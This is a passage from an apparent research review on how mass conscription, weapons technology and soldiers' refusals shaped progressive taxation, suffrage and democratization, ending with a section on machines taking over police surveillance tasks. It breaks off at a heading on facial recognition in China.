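Scheve and Stasavage think that mass war changed which arguments people found convincing. In peacetime, supporters of progressive taxes mostly said that the rich could afford to pay more, and opponents said that everyone should pay the same rate. Once the state was conscripting some men while others stayed at home and made money, supporters could argue that taxing the rich would compensate for this unequal treatment. To test this, Scheve and Stasavage classified speeches on income tax in the British Parliament. The share of fairness arguments that were compensatory rose from less than 6 percent before the war to 62 percent during it.

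Hemel points out that Scheve and Stasavage's figure includes, as well as speeches about soldiers, speeches saying that the rich should pay because they were profiting from the war, or because taxes on goods fell mainly on the poor. British workers had all these grievances. The government lowered the income at which people began to pay income tax from £160 to £130 a year. This and inflation helped triple the number of taxpayers, from 1.2 million in 1914 to 3.7 million in 1918. The government also raised duties on tea and other goods, and in 1915 it banned strikes in munitions work. Hemel doubts, too, that soldiers' sacrifice is a reason to tax the rich in particular, because if young men are risking their lives, everyone who stays at home owes them something.

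He suggests that ordinary people may have won because they had the stronger bargaining position, regardless of who had the better argument. Armies then needed enormous numbers of young men, whom the rich could not supply themselves, and people who control something scarce can demand more for it. On this view, wartime taxes on the rich fit the exchange channel more closely, and politicians presented a hard bargain as a matter of fairness.

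A simple bargain doesn't explain the timing well, because top tax rates often peaked after governments had stopped needing soldiers. Britain's top rate reached 60 percent in 1920. The American top rate stayed above 90 percent for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70 percent just as the United States was sending more troops to Vietnam. Hemel concedes that neither explanation accounts for how long the high rates lasted. He also notes that by the 1960s many of the men paying these rates had fought in the Second World War, so the state was asking them for a second sacrifice.

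British ministers were worried about working-class voters and unions after the war. The number of workers on strike had risen from 300,000 in 1914 to 2 million in 1919. In 1920 the Conservative Chancellor, Austen Chamberlain, wanted to keep and extend the tax on excess profits. He warned his own MPs that if they refused, they would get it "and a Capital Levy from someone else", meaning a one-off tax on wealth from the Labour Party. Lloyd George told colleagues that the government must avoid looking like a "class" government. These remarks fit the threat channel, though much of the threat now came through elections.

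Replacing soldiers with machines would weaken the case for taxing the rich on either account, but resentment of war profits does not depend on conscription. Britain introduced its excess profits duty in 1915, before it conscripted anyone, as a compromise with organized labour. The duty took 50 percent of profits above a pre-war standard, and later 80 percent. But volunteers were already dying in large numbers by then. Still, a war fought mostly by machines would presumably bring large profits to the companies that made the machines, and voters could object to those profits even if few of their sons had been killed.

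### The home addresses of the British dead

Comparisons between countries cannot easily separate fairness from debt, because the countries that drafted the most men usually also borrowed heavily. Tchaouchev tried to get round this by comparing constituencies within Britain, which all shared the same national debt, though some had lost far more of their men than others. Local deaths should have made no difference if voters and MPs responded only to the debt, but if the losses themselves turned people towards taxing the rich, the places that lost most should have turned furthest.

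Tchaouchev began with 839,626 records of soldiers who died fighting for the United Kingdom in the First World War, taken from the Commonwealth War Graves Commission. Many include a short text with the name and address of the dead man's parents or wife. He used ChatGPT to pick out the addresses and then mapped them. In a sample checked by hand, about 90 percent of the locations were accurate to within a parish. Many records had no usable text, and he left out Scotland for lack of census data and Ireland because it never had conscription. This left 358,690 deaths in England and Wales, between 60 and 70 percent of the two countries' total, spread over 509 constituencies.

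He also needed to know how many men each constituency had sent, but a German bomb had destroyed nearly two-thirds of the army's service records in 1940. He therefore used the 1911 census to count the men and boys who would be old enough for conscription by 1918, and subtracted those in protected jobs such as coal mining and steelmaking. His fatality rate is the number of deaths divided by this number. The median rate was 6.3 percent, and rates ranged from 1.3 percent in Southwark North in London to 26.5 percent in Sheffield Central.

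Tchaouchev calls this the fatality rate of conscripts, but the dead include many men who volunteered before conscription began in 1916. Some volunteers came from jobs that the government later protected, so they could be counted in the deaths but not in the men at risk. That could exaggerate the rate in steel and mining towns, where Labour was likely to do well anyway. This may partly explain Sheffield's extraordinary figure.

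Across the seven general elections from 1918 to 1935, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote for each extra point of local fatalities. The other five versions of the analysis give estimates from 0.38 to 0.51. Most versions control for the Conservative vote in 1910, local occupations, population density and other local features, and most compare constituencies only within the same county. Controlling for occupations should reduce the problem with steel and mining towns but may not remove it.

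The effect is modest. A constituency with a fatality rate 3 points higher than another's, a typical gap, would have a left-wing vote about 1.4 points higher, while the average seat was won by 21 points. But about one race in six was decided by less than 5 points, and Tchaouchev estimates that a fatality rate 3 points higher everywhere would have given the left 91 more seats over the seven elections combined, 23 of them in 1923. The effect was largest that year, just before Labour formed its first government, at 0.67 points of vote share for each point of fatalities. It was too small to distinguish from zero in 1924 and 1931. The Conservative vote did not change detectably with local deaths, while the Liberals did worse where more men had died, so Labour probably gained partly at the Liberals' expense.

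### How MPs voted on taxes

Bereaved families might have voted Labour for reasons unrelated to tax, such as anger at the politicians who had run the war. Tchaouchev therefore also examined 424 House of Commons votes on tax policy between 1918 and 1935. He classified each side of every vote as for or against progressive taxation. He compared MPs of the same party so that the results would not just reflect Labour's success in places with many dead.

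For each extra point of local fatalities, an MP voted for progressive taxation about 0.06 more times a year, compared with an average of 4.7. When Tchaouchev analysed the parties separately, he found a clear effect only among Conservatives, who cast 0.03 more such votes a year for each point, compared with an average of 0.67. A typical 3-point gap in fatalities therefore meant about one extra vote per Conservative MP every eleven years. Even this small effect is notable because British parties punished MPs who broke ranks, and it suggests that some Conservatives feared losing their seats. The estimate for Labour MPs was larger but too uncertain to show whether local deaths affected their votes.

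Tchaouchev found that local deaths had a clear effect only on votes about wealth taxes, which included inheritance tax, land tax and the excess profits duty. He found no detectable effect on votes about income tax. This pattern fits the British campaign for a "conscription of riches", which targeted owners of capital and war profiteers. But it makes his study weaker support for the claim that anger over conscription drove up income tax, the tax that rose most sharply in the comparisons between countries.

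Tchaouchev says his evidence does not rule out a need for money as a cause of progressive taxes, and he thinks both causes probably operated. His method could not measure their relative importance, because comparing constituencies cancels out anything that affected all of them equally, including the debt, the strikes of 1919 and any sense of unfairness felt just as strongly in towns with few dead. Fairness could therefore account for much more of the national tax rise than these local differences suggest, or for very little of it. Survey experiments can test fairness arguments more directly, but people answering questions in peacetime are in a very different position from families who have lost a son.

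### Local deaths in Italy and Germany

In Italy, losses in the same war eventually helped the right as well as the left. Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues (2022) found in *War, socialism, and the rise of fascism* that the Socialists did better in 1919 in municipalities that had lost more soldiers, a result Tchaouchev cites as a parallel to Britain. Where war deaths had strengthened the Socialists, Fascist squads later became more active and the Fascist party won more votes in 1924. Those votes came mainly from people who had supported other right-wing parties and now feared socialism, and local landowners helped the movement grow.

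*War and nationalism* (De Juan, Haass and colleagues, 2024) finds that German counties where a larger share of military casualties had died gave more support to nationalist parties, including the Nazis. The effect came more from civilians than from veterans, and it was stronger in places with an older tradition of commemorating war, which suggests that grief had strengthened people's attachment to the nation.

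Tchaouchev suggests that grievances from war may push voters towards extremes, and that other conditions determine which extreme gains. In Britain, an established Labour Party could turn these grievances into demands for taxes on wealth, and its opponents kept competing with it in elections. Italian landowners and their allies responded to similar Socialist gains with violence, and within a few years the Fascists had abolished free elections. Heavy losses in a mass war may give ordinary people a strong claim on the rich, but they can also frighten the rich into supporting a dictatorship.

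## Two centuries of data on weapons, army size and democracy

Armies of millions are recent and may prove short-lived. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) measured the size of thirteen great powers' armed forces between 1600 and 2000. They argue that new transport and communications first made mass armies possible and later made them less useful. If they are right, whatever leverage ordinary people had as soldiers depended on a particular stage of technology.

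### Railways and the size of armies

Before railways, an army mostly ate what it found along its route, so the farmland it crossed limited its size. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Trains removed that limit by carrying food and ammunition to the troops, and the telegraph let generals command much larger forces. Onorato and colleagues date the change to 1859, when France, in its Italian campaign, became the first country to make major use of railways in a war.

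Their averages for great powers at war show how late the mass army arrived.

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew in every century, but until 1900 they grew roughly in line with population. The share of people in uniform then doubled, mainly because of the two world wars. The share matters more than the total for the bargaining theory because it measures how much of the population a government had to persuade or compel to fight.

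Onorato and colleagues compared each country with its own average and found that wartime forces were about 2 million larger after 1859. When they added the length of each country's railways to the analysis, every extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops, or 32,000 to 35,000 after they allowed for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time. With track included, there was no longer a clear difference between the periods before and after 1859, as one would expect if railways had caused the increase.

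Onorato and colleagues argue that governments did not generally build railways because they wanted large armies, since those expecting war tended to take control of existing railways and, with a few exceptions, did not lay more track. They also compared Britain's army with its navy, which had much less use for trains. Between 1813 and 1917 the number of soldiers rose by 1,231 percent and the number of sailors by a little over 150 percent. Part of that gap must reflect the kind of war Britain was fighting in 1917, but the link between railways and army size also appeared in a sample of 60 countries.

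### What the French Revolution changed

Onorato and colleagues found no clear increase in the size of the great powers' armies after 1789, although many scholars date mass warfare to 1793, when revolutionary France declared a *levée en masse*, a general call to arms. France had 364,000 men under arms at its peak in the 1740s and 732,000 in 1794. Its population had also grown, so the share in uniform rose by only about 60 percent, to 2.7 percent, and by 1797 it was back down to 1.4 percent. Napoleon raised it to 2.7 percent again in 1812. By 1918 the French armed forces were 6.6 times larger than in 1812 and included more than 15 percent of the population.

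The *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* notes that the figures for Napoleon's army are its strength on paper, so the actual number of soldiers may have been lower. Still, 2.7 percent is above the 2 percent threshold that some tax studies use for mass mobilization. The revolutionaries had good reason to worry about whether men would fight, even if their army was small by the standards of 1918.

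In *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a review of the economic history of war, Eloranta and Hoffman conclude that the Revolutionary and Napoleonic conflicts did change the nature of warfare. This is compatible with a modest rise in army size, because soldiers who feel loyal to a nation may fight differently. Onorato and colleagues also found signs that national feeling, measured crudely by literacy, helped states raise larger armies once railways could supply them.

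As railway networks grew, the great powers also became more likely to adopt universal conscription, a draft with no exemption for property owners and no option to buy a replacement. Railways did not predict conscription in general, which several states had used long before. Universal conscription did not always bring universal male suffrage. Austria made its draft universal in 1868 and Russia in 1874, when neither had a parliament elected by all men.

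Onorato and colleagues found that democracies at war put about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in uniform than other great powers did. This fits the idea that people with political rights are more willing to fight, or at least easier to draft, but it does not show that governments granted those rights to raise armies.

### Did precision weapons end the mass army?

Radar, lasers, computers and satellites let states hit distant targets accurately. States then have less need to gather large numbers of soldiers in one place, and doing so becomes more dangerous. In the late 1970s, Soviet planners began to fear that American precision weapons would wreck their plan to push a mass army quickly across Europe.

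Onorato and colleagues used the acquisition of cruise missiles as a proxy for this whole group of technologies. In wartime, great powers with cruise missiles mobilized a share of their population that was 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points smaller. That difference is large relative to the twentieth-century average of 3.4 percent, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on railways. The great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and the link disappears if both world wars are left out. Nuclear weapons give similar results, so the data cannot show which weapon mattered. Having cruise missiles also did not reliably predict whether a country still had conscription.

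France's army shrank too, but Onorato and colleagues point out that France faced no conflict in those years that required a large army. A long war between great powers would better test whether precision weapons have made mass armies unnecessary.

### Better weapons and the survival of autocracies

Weapons can weaken ordinary people's political leverage even if the army stays the same size. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) tracks when countries adopted 29 military technologies that governments could also use against their own people. The data cover 169 countries between 1820 and 2010.

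They combined the technologies into an index. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) describes an updated version. It sorts weapons into categories such as small arms, machine guns, artillery and tanks, and ranks the weapons in each category from least to most advanced. A country gets a point for each weapon it uses and keeps the point after replacing that weapon with a better one. Box-magazine rifles are the sixth step in small arms, and automatic machine guns are the second step in theirs. A country with those two weapons and nothing in the other categories would score 6 + 2 = 8.

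The index records which kinds of weapon a government has but not how many, and it counts a better musket as the same size of step as a new generation of jet fighter. It covers only equipment designed to kill, so it leaves out cameras, phone tapping and police databases. The 2025 version added armed drones, and *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) describes a further expansion to 31 technologies, including ballistic missiles. The index still excludes automated surveillance, although a government could rely heavily on it to control a population.

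Hariri and Wingender found that autocracies with more advanced weapons than the median autocracy were half as likely to become democracies as those with less advanced weapons at the same level of income. They compared countries at similar incomes because richer countries can afford better weapons and may also face stronger demands for democracy.

The updated data suggest how weapons have this effect. Hariri and Wingender used records going back to about 1900 to examine what happened after popular resistance movements began. In autocracies with less advanced weapons, the chance of democratization was about 15 percentage points higher a year after resistance began, and it stayed higher for several years. In better-armed autocracies, resistance made no clear difference. This is some of the best evidence that weapons weaken the threat channel.

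Most of the difference in how often the two groups democratized arose before the Second World War and after 1989. Cold War patronage, in which the superpowers gave friendly autocrats weapons along with money and diplomatic protection, therefore cannot be the main explanation.

Advanced weapons also made other kinds of regime change less likely, except military coups. An autocrat with modern arms was therefore safer from the public, but his own army was as much of a threat as before. Hariri and Wingender suggest that better weapons make officers more able to seize power but less inclined to, because they like having good equipment.

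At the same level of military spending, countries with more advanced weapons had fewer soldiers. But a large army does not seem to help the public much. Hariri and Wingender cite Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo's finding that autocracies with more soldiers per inhabitant were less likely to democratize.

### Using neighbours' weapons to test for cause

A ruler who buys tanks because he is determined to keep power may also jail his opponents, censor the press and pay his officers well. His regime might survive for those other reasons, and researchers could wrongly attribute its survival to the tanks.

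To deal with this, Hariri and Wingender used other countries' weapons to predict each country's own, giving more weight to countries nearby. Suppose two autocracies are equally poor, but only one has neighbours with tanks. That one will probably get tanks sooner, whatever its ruler thinks of his opponents. If countries in its position also democratize less often, tanks are more likely to be the cause. Economists call such a predictor an instrumental variable. Neighbours' weapons do seem to predict a country's own, since in the 2025 data countries adopted a new weapon three to seven years sooner if a neighbour had adopted it within a decade of its invention.

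The method also requires neighbours' weapons to affect a country's politics only through that country's own weapons. This is harder to establish, because a heavily armed neighbour might start a war or disrupt trade, and either could change the country's chances of democracy. But Hariri and Wingender reported that their predictor had no clear connection with income, trade, wars or military disputes.

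Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the study using the original data and code. The main results held when they left out any one country, decade or region. They also held when newer weapons were given more weight, so that in 2000 a weapon adopted in 1999 counted a hundred times as much as one adopted in 1900. Some estimates became less certain but barely changed in size or direction.

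The checks on the causal method did less well. Sen and colleagues shuffled the predictor at random 1,000 times and counted how often its connection with each of four other factors was at least as strong as in the real data. This happened once for income, 21 times for wars, and never for trade or military disputes. By this test, the predictor was connected with all four, so neighbours' weapons may have affected democracy in some other way.

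Sen and colleagues caution that, as a shortcut, they shuffled the finished predictor, because rebuilding it each time would have taken about ten days of computing. Shuffling also breaks up the similarities between neighbouring countries and between consecutive years, which can make coincidences look rarer than they are. The link between advanced weapons and lasting autocracy therefore still holds after the replication, but the claim that weapons caused the autocracies to last is less secure than the original study implied.

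### Countries whose weapons outran their development

Hariri and Wingender later used the same kind of data to ask why so few countries outside Western Europe followed its path to democracy. In their summary of *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* (The Journal of Politics), they report that since 1850 non-Western countries have generally adopted new weapons much faster than other new technologies. This creates what they call a "coercive imbalance", in which a government has modern arms while its society is still poor and has little organized demand for political reform.

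In Western Europe, by contrast, weapons and industry developed together. Hariri and Wingender point out that Krupp and Vickers made steel before they made guns. The industrial growth that gave governments better artillery also produced a middle class that wanted political rights. Rulers elsewhere could buy the artillery without industrializing, so they faced much weaker opposition at home.

They find that countries with a larger imbalance were less democratic, more repressive and had more corrupt bureaucracies. These countries also invested less in censuses and other statistics, perhaps because a government with modern weapons had less need to find taxpayers and conscripts. The journal reproduced the analysis. But the causal argument again depends on how weapons spread between countries, so the doubts about the 2023 method probably apply here too.

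Germany doesn't fit this explanation well. It was one of the world's leading industrial countries and made its own weapons, yet it became a dictatorship in 1933. A balance between arms and industry may help people win democracy but not be enough to preserve it. These studies mostly concern how autocracies become democratic, so they are of little use for predicting what happens when an established democracy stops needing its citizens as soldiers.

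### What happened after the draft ended

The end of conscription is the closest historical parallel to automating an army. Governments stopped relying on conscripts, whose cooperation, according to the exchange theory, they had once gained by extending the vote. The United States went from about 3.5 million people on active duty in 1968, or 1.8 percent of its population, to about 1.4 million, or 0.5 percent, in 2000. The parallel is far from exact, since the remaining soldiers were paid volunteers rather than machines, and the police were still human.

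No rich democracy that ended the draft has since taken the vote away from workers or women, and several have extended it to more people. Britain lowered its voting age nine years after its last call-up. In 2002, Canada's Supreme Court struck down a law that barred many prisoners from voting, more than half a century after the country's last conscripts left service. Governments and courts evidently had reasons to extend the vote that were unrelated to recruiting soldiers.

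Some Americans did lose the vote. The number barred from voting because of a criminal conviction rose from about 1.2 million in 1976 to about 6 million in 2016, then fell to about 4 million in 2024. The increase came mainly from a large rise in convictions under existing laws, many of which date from the nineteenth century. The end of the draft is not an obvious cause, but the increase shows that millions of people can lose the vote without a general effort to restrict voting rights.

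Taxes and welfare spending moved in different directions. The tax rates below exclude surcharges and social contributions, and the public social spending figures are approximate shares of national output.

| Country | Draft ended | Top income tax rate then | Top rate in 2019 | Social spending then | Social spending in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1960 | 89% | 45% | 10% | 20% |
| United States | 1973 | 70% | 37% | 13% (1980) | 18% |
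| France | 2001 | 53% | 45% | 28% | 31% |
| Germany | 2011 | 45% | 45% | 26% | 26% |

British and American top tax rates fell over the long run, as the theory would predict, but the timing fits poorly. Britain raised its top rate on earnings from 75 to 83 percent in 1974, fourteen years after its last call-up, and did not begin its major cuts until 1979. Sweden's top rate fell from above 80 percent in the late 1970s to about 50 percent by 1991, while the country was still drafting young men. Sweden also abolished its inheritance and wealth taxes before it suspended conscription in 2010. Norway abolished its inheritance tax in 2014 and extended compulsory military service to women the following year.

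These cases show that peacetime conscription did not keep taxes on the rich high. They are weaker evidence against the fair-burden argument, which depends on the sacrifices of a mass war. A man who was 20 in 1945 was 54 when Britain began its cuts, and younger voters did not remember those sacrifices. A slow decline in taxes on the rich after 1945 would fit that argument. It would also fit several other explanations, including the high inflation and slow growth of the 1970s and governments' increasing worry that rich people and companies would move their money abroad.

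The growth of welfare spending is harder to reconcile with a general loss of bargaining power. Onorato and colleagues note that many scholars credit mass warfare with helping to create the welfare state, a claim they trace to the social researcher Richard Titmuss. Yet British welfare spending roughly doubled as a share of national output after the draft ended. Much of the growth in rich countries went to pensions and health care for ageing populations. Pensioners are of little military use, but they vote in large numbers, so politicians who cut their benefits risk losing office.

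### Why the vote outlasted the draft

The survival of the vote refutes the claim that people must remain useful as soldiers to keep their political rights. Soldiering could still have helped them win those rights, because, as in the earlier worked example, withdrawing the vote may be too politically damaging. A politician who proposes to take the vote away from people who already have it gives every rival an obvious issue to campaign on.

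The vote would also have survived if military service had never mattered much, so its survival doesn't help us choose between the two explanations. Policies that governments can reverse more easily provide slightly better evidence. A new budget can cut a top tax rate, whereas taking the vote from most adults would require an open confrontation with them. If ordinary people had lost some leverage but rights were hard to withdraw, we would expect top rates to fall while the vote survived, and they did. But welfare spending rose, which counts against that reading, since a budget can cut benefits too.

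Governments have sometimes taken the vote back. In May 1850, after left-wing gains in by-elections, the French assembly imposed a three-year residence requirement that removed nearly 3 million of about 9.6 million voters. France had conscription at the time, but it did not protect them. Louis-Napoleon, the president, restored universal male suffrage when he seized power in December 1851. He later ruled as emperor, and his officials managed the elections.

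In Louisiana, about 130,000 Black men were registered to vote in 1896. A new state constitution in 1898 introduced literacy and property tests, and by 1904 fewer than 1,400 were registered. The state's rulers risked little by taking away the vote, because Black voters had few powerful allies and the national government had long since stopped using troops to protect them in the South. Automated policing might put a much larger group in the same position.

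Rulers can also make votes matter less without restricting who can vote. Hungary ended peacetime conscription in 2004. After 2010 its governing party redrew constituencies and brought much of the media under friendly owners, while giving the vote to many ethnic Hungarians abroad. Turkey still had conscription, but this did not stop the president from amassing power or the courts from jailing opposition politicians. The number of people entitled to vote does not reflect the damage in either country.

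The good record of rich democracies since they ended the draft is also short. Suppose 15 of them have each gone 30 years without conscription or a major withdrawal of the vote, making 450 country-years. A standard statistical rule divides 3 by the number of observations to find the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no events, here about 0.7 percent a year. At that rate, a country would have a 28 percent chance of a major withdrawal over 50 years. The true risk may be close to zero, but 450 country-years are too few to establish that, especially since these countries share allies, trade and political habits. Throughout those years, a government that wanted to take the vote away would also have needed human soldiers and police to enforce its decision.

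## Refusals by soldiers and police, and the automation of policing

Political scientists have tested the refusal channel, in which soldiers or police refuse to act against the public, by listing protest campaigns and recording how each one ended. The best-known list is in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008), which compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a region. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, and violent ones 26 percent.

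Stephan and Chenoweth counted only large-scale refusals by security forces to carry out orders as defections, excluding a few desertions or disloyalty among civil servants. Such defections occurred in about 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of successful violent ones. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns therefore succeeded without a large defection.

They also reported that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed, but this figure compares odds, not probabilities. If a campaign has a 20 percent chance of success, its odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 46.5 gives almost 12 to 1, or a chance of about 92 percent, which is less than a fivefold increase. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, and defections had no clear effect on violent ones. In a later book, Chenoweth and Stephan put the increase at 60 percent,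 according to Grewal's *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (2023).

Stephan and Chenoweth expected soldiers to defect more readily when protesters were peaceful, but the difference they found could have been due to chance. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, suggest that the result was inconclusive partly because researchers had lumped together several kinds of disloyalty. They found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticize the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and joining the other side were more common in violent campaigns.

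### Did refusals bring governments down?

Soldiers and police have good reason to abandon a government they expect to fall, because the winners may punish those who stayed loyal. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarizes research by Christoph Dworschak, who argues that forces decide whether to join an uprising partly by judging who is likely to win. If most defections happen for this reason, they would come just before governments fall but do little to bring them down. Stephan and Chenoweth could not rule this out, because their data describe each campaign in its peak year and do not show whether the defection or the turning point came first.

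Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, reduced this problem by recording how the army first responded. They identified 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful protests threatened a dictator and the police could not contain them, so he needed the army. In 15 of these cases the army shifted its loyalty, either staying in its barracks or openly backing the protesters. The outcomes in their data are as follows.

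| Army's first response | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale repression | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of the 5 with known outcomes |

The army's choice had less effect on whether the dictator fell than on whether the country became democratic. Most dictators fell even when the army fired on the crowds, usually because their own allies then turned on them. In Poland in 1970, for example, soldiers and police put down a shipyard workers' uprising, and the Politburo soon removed the party leader, Władysław Gomułka, but Communist rule continued. Democracy was about three times as common when the army shifted its loyalty as when it repressed the protests.

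Some of that gap may be due to timing. Eleven of the 15 loyalty shifts happened between 1982 and 1998, when democracy was spreading and the Soviet Union was abandoning its allies. In the eight cases from 2011 onwards, only Tunisia's army shifted its loyalty without staging a coup.

Refusals can also leave the military in charge. Croissant and colleagues classify Egypt in 2013 as a coup, although huge crowds had called for President Morsi to leave office. openDemocracy reports signs that senior officers and protest organizers had coordinated their plans for months. In a study of nonviolent revolutions between 1945 and 2013, Sean Paul Ashley found that those involving defections were more likely to lead to coups and civil wars, and produced less democratic governments. This seems to conflict with the good record of loyalty shifts in the table. However, the two studies define their cases differently,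 and Ashley looked only at revolutions that succeeded, which excludes the uprisings that failed because nobody defected.

All these lists omit most protests that the police stopped early. Stephan and Chenoweth called this the major limitation of their data. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang, 2026) now includes any reported episode that lasted more than a week and involved at least a thousand people. Even that threshold would exclude a movement whose organizers the police arrested before its first march.

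Protest movements have been failing more often. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth attributes the decline to cleverer governments and changes in the movements. An earlier summary of her work by Waging Nonviolence (2017) lists inexperienced organizers, more movements with a violent fringe, and governments' greater skill at preventing defections as possible reasons. If she is right about defections, refusal was becoming a weaker check on governments while nearly all soldiers and police were still human.

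### How rulers keep their forces loyal

Grewal describes three common ways rulers guard against soldiers refusing orders. A ruler can fill the army with members of his own ethnic or religious group, as Bashar al-Assad did in Syria with Alawites, who could be sent against a mostly Sunni uprising. He can build up rival militias or paramilitary units that will act if the army won't. Or he can give officers high pay, large budgets and political influence.

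The first method is the most dependable in a crackdown. Rival units may obey, but the neglected regular army may abandon the ruler, as Tunisia's did in 2011. Money goes mostly to senior officers, so ordinary soldiers may still side with the crowd. Generals who doubt that their men will fire have a reason not to give the order.

Algeria's army killed hundreds of protesters in 1988 but did not fire on the huge crowds of 2019 and 2020. During the later protests, Grewal used Facebook advertisements to survey 2,235 people who said they were serving or had served in the Algerian military. Their answers suggested that the army held back because the protesters were peaceful and friendly to soldiers, and because many in the military regretted the repression of the 1990s, which had led to civil war. Respondents were more willing to repress protests after reading about protesters' demands for civilian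 control of the army, or about Russia's support for the government. The sample may not represent the whole military, and respondents may not act under orders as they say they would in a survey.

If soldiers refuse because they identify with the crowd, conscripts should refuse more often than professionals. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, found that Algerians reminded that their army was largely conscripted expected less repression and were more willing to protest. Between 1945 and 2013, a nonviolent campaign was also about twice as likely to begin in a given year in countries with conscription as in countries without it, and conscription was associated with more defections and more successful campaigns.

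*Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson, 2025) studied more than 36,000 days of protest in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015 and found no evidence that conscript armies were less violent towards protesters. Governments with conscripts were more likely to send soldiers against protests. The study found weak evidence that violence was less likely where a larger share of the population served.

The two sets of results are compatible. People may protest because they believe conscripts will not shoot, even if that belief is usually wrong. Conscripts might also behave differently in large campaigns that threaten a government, which are rare among thousands of ordinary protest days. Still, the daily data make it doubtful that bringing back the draft would protect protesters much.

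### Bangladesh, Madagascar and Iran

In July 2024 students in Bangladesh began protesting against civil service job quotas, and the government responded with force. UN investigators estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 15 July and 5 August, most of them shot by security forces. The army had been enforcing a curfew since 20 July. On the evening of 4 August its chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, and his senior officers decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. Crowds marched on Dhaka the next day, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India.

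The generals' decision almost certainly hastened her fall and saved lives. But it came after almost three weeks of killing, when the protests had grown so large that stopping them would have required a massacre. The police had kept shooting. Pay may have helped the protesters here, because Bangladeshi soldiers earn much more on UN peacekeeping missions than at home. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, later said the UN had warned the army that it could lose its place in those missions if it joined the crackdown. The army said it knew of no such warning.

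Protests in Madagascar began on 25 September 2025 over power and water cuts. The UN counted at least 22 deaths in the first days, a figure the government disputed. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and administration, urged other forces to refuse orders to shoot and joined the demonstrators in the capital. Three days later parliament impeached President Andry Rajoelina, who had already left the country, and CAPSAT's Colonel Michael Randrianirina announced that the military was taking power. He became president on 17 October.

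This refusal was more decisive than the one in Bangladesh because other units followed CAPSAT, leaving President Rajoelina with nobody to defend him. It also put a colonel in office. CAPSAT had helped bring Rajoelina to power 16 years earlier, in 2009.

Shopkeepers in Tehran began protesting on 28 December 2025 over the collapse of the currency, and the unrest spread across Iran. On 8 and 9 January 2026 the authorities cut off the internet and security forces shot into crowds in many cities. The government put the number of dead at 3,117, and human rights groups gave much higher figures. No large unit is known to have refused orders to fire, and the protests subsided.

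Iran has several of the defences that Grewal describes. The Revolutionary Guards are separate from the regular army, control large businesses and select members for ideological loyalty. They also oversee the Basij, a volunteer militia that the government uses against protesters. The Guards' commanders could expect to lose their wealth, and perhaps their lives, if the regime fell. We cannot tell from three hand-picked cases whether these defences explain the difference, but the earlier record is similar. In the data from Croissant and colleagues, the armies of Bangladesh in 1990 and Madagascar in 1991 shifted their loyalty, while Iran's military repressed protests in 1978 and 2009. The shah still lost power after the 1978 crackdown.

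### Which police tasks machines can do

Machines have taken over much more of the police work of identifying protesters, following them and predicting what they will do next than of clearing the streets and arresting people.

| Task | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Match faces, number plates and phones to records | Check matches and decide whom to pursue |
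| Tracking | Follow people across cameras, phone networks and drone video | Choose targets and send officers |
| Predicting | Flag people or places as risks | Decide what to do about each flag |
| Dispersing | Drop tear gas and broadcast orders from drones | Fly the drones and hold the streets |
| Arresting | Locate the suspect | Seize, search, transport and guard people |

Since 2025, American immigration officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which lets them photograph a stranger's face and search government records for a name. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* reports that officials have used this app and the facial recognition company Clearview AI to identify and punish protesters, but gives no numbers. In June 2025, the US border agency flew Predator drones over protests in Los Angeles to supply video to officers on the ground. Many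 American police departments now send small drones to emergency calls before officers arrive.

Prediction can lead to mass arrests, but only if enough people carry them out. In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government interned large numbers of Uyghurs, a police computer system combined data from checkpoints, cameras and phones to list suspicious people. According to a leaked official bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which the bulletin called education and training, and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. The system made it possible to select so many people so quickly, but officers still had to collect them and guards had to hold them.

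Police are at an early stage of using machines to disperse crowds. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi, and some farmers flew kites to try to bring the drones down. The police also needed concrete barriers and many officers to hold the road. Georgetown Security Studies Review mentions Chinese police robots that could attack dissidents, but gives no example of robots breaking up a protest by themselves. Battlefield machines are more advanced, but killing an enemy is simpler than arresting someone.

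### Facial recognition and unrest in China

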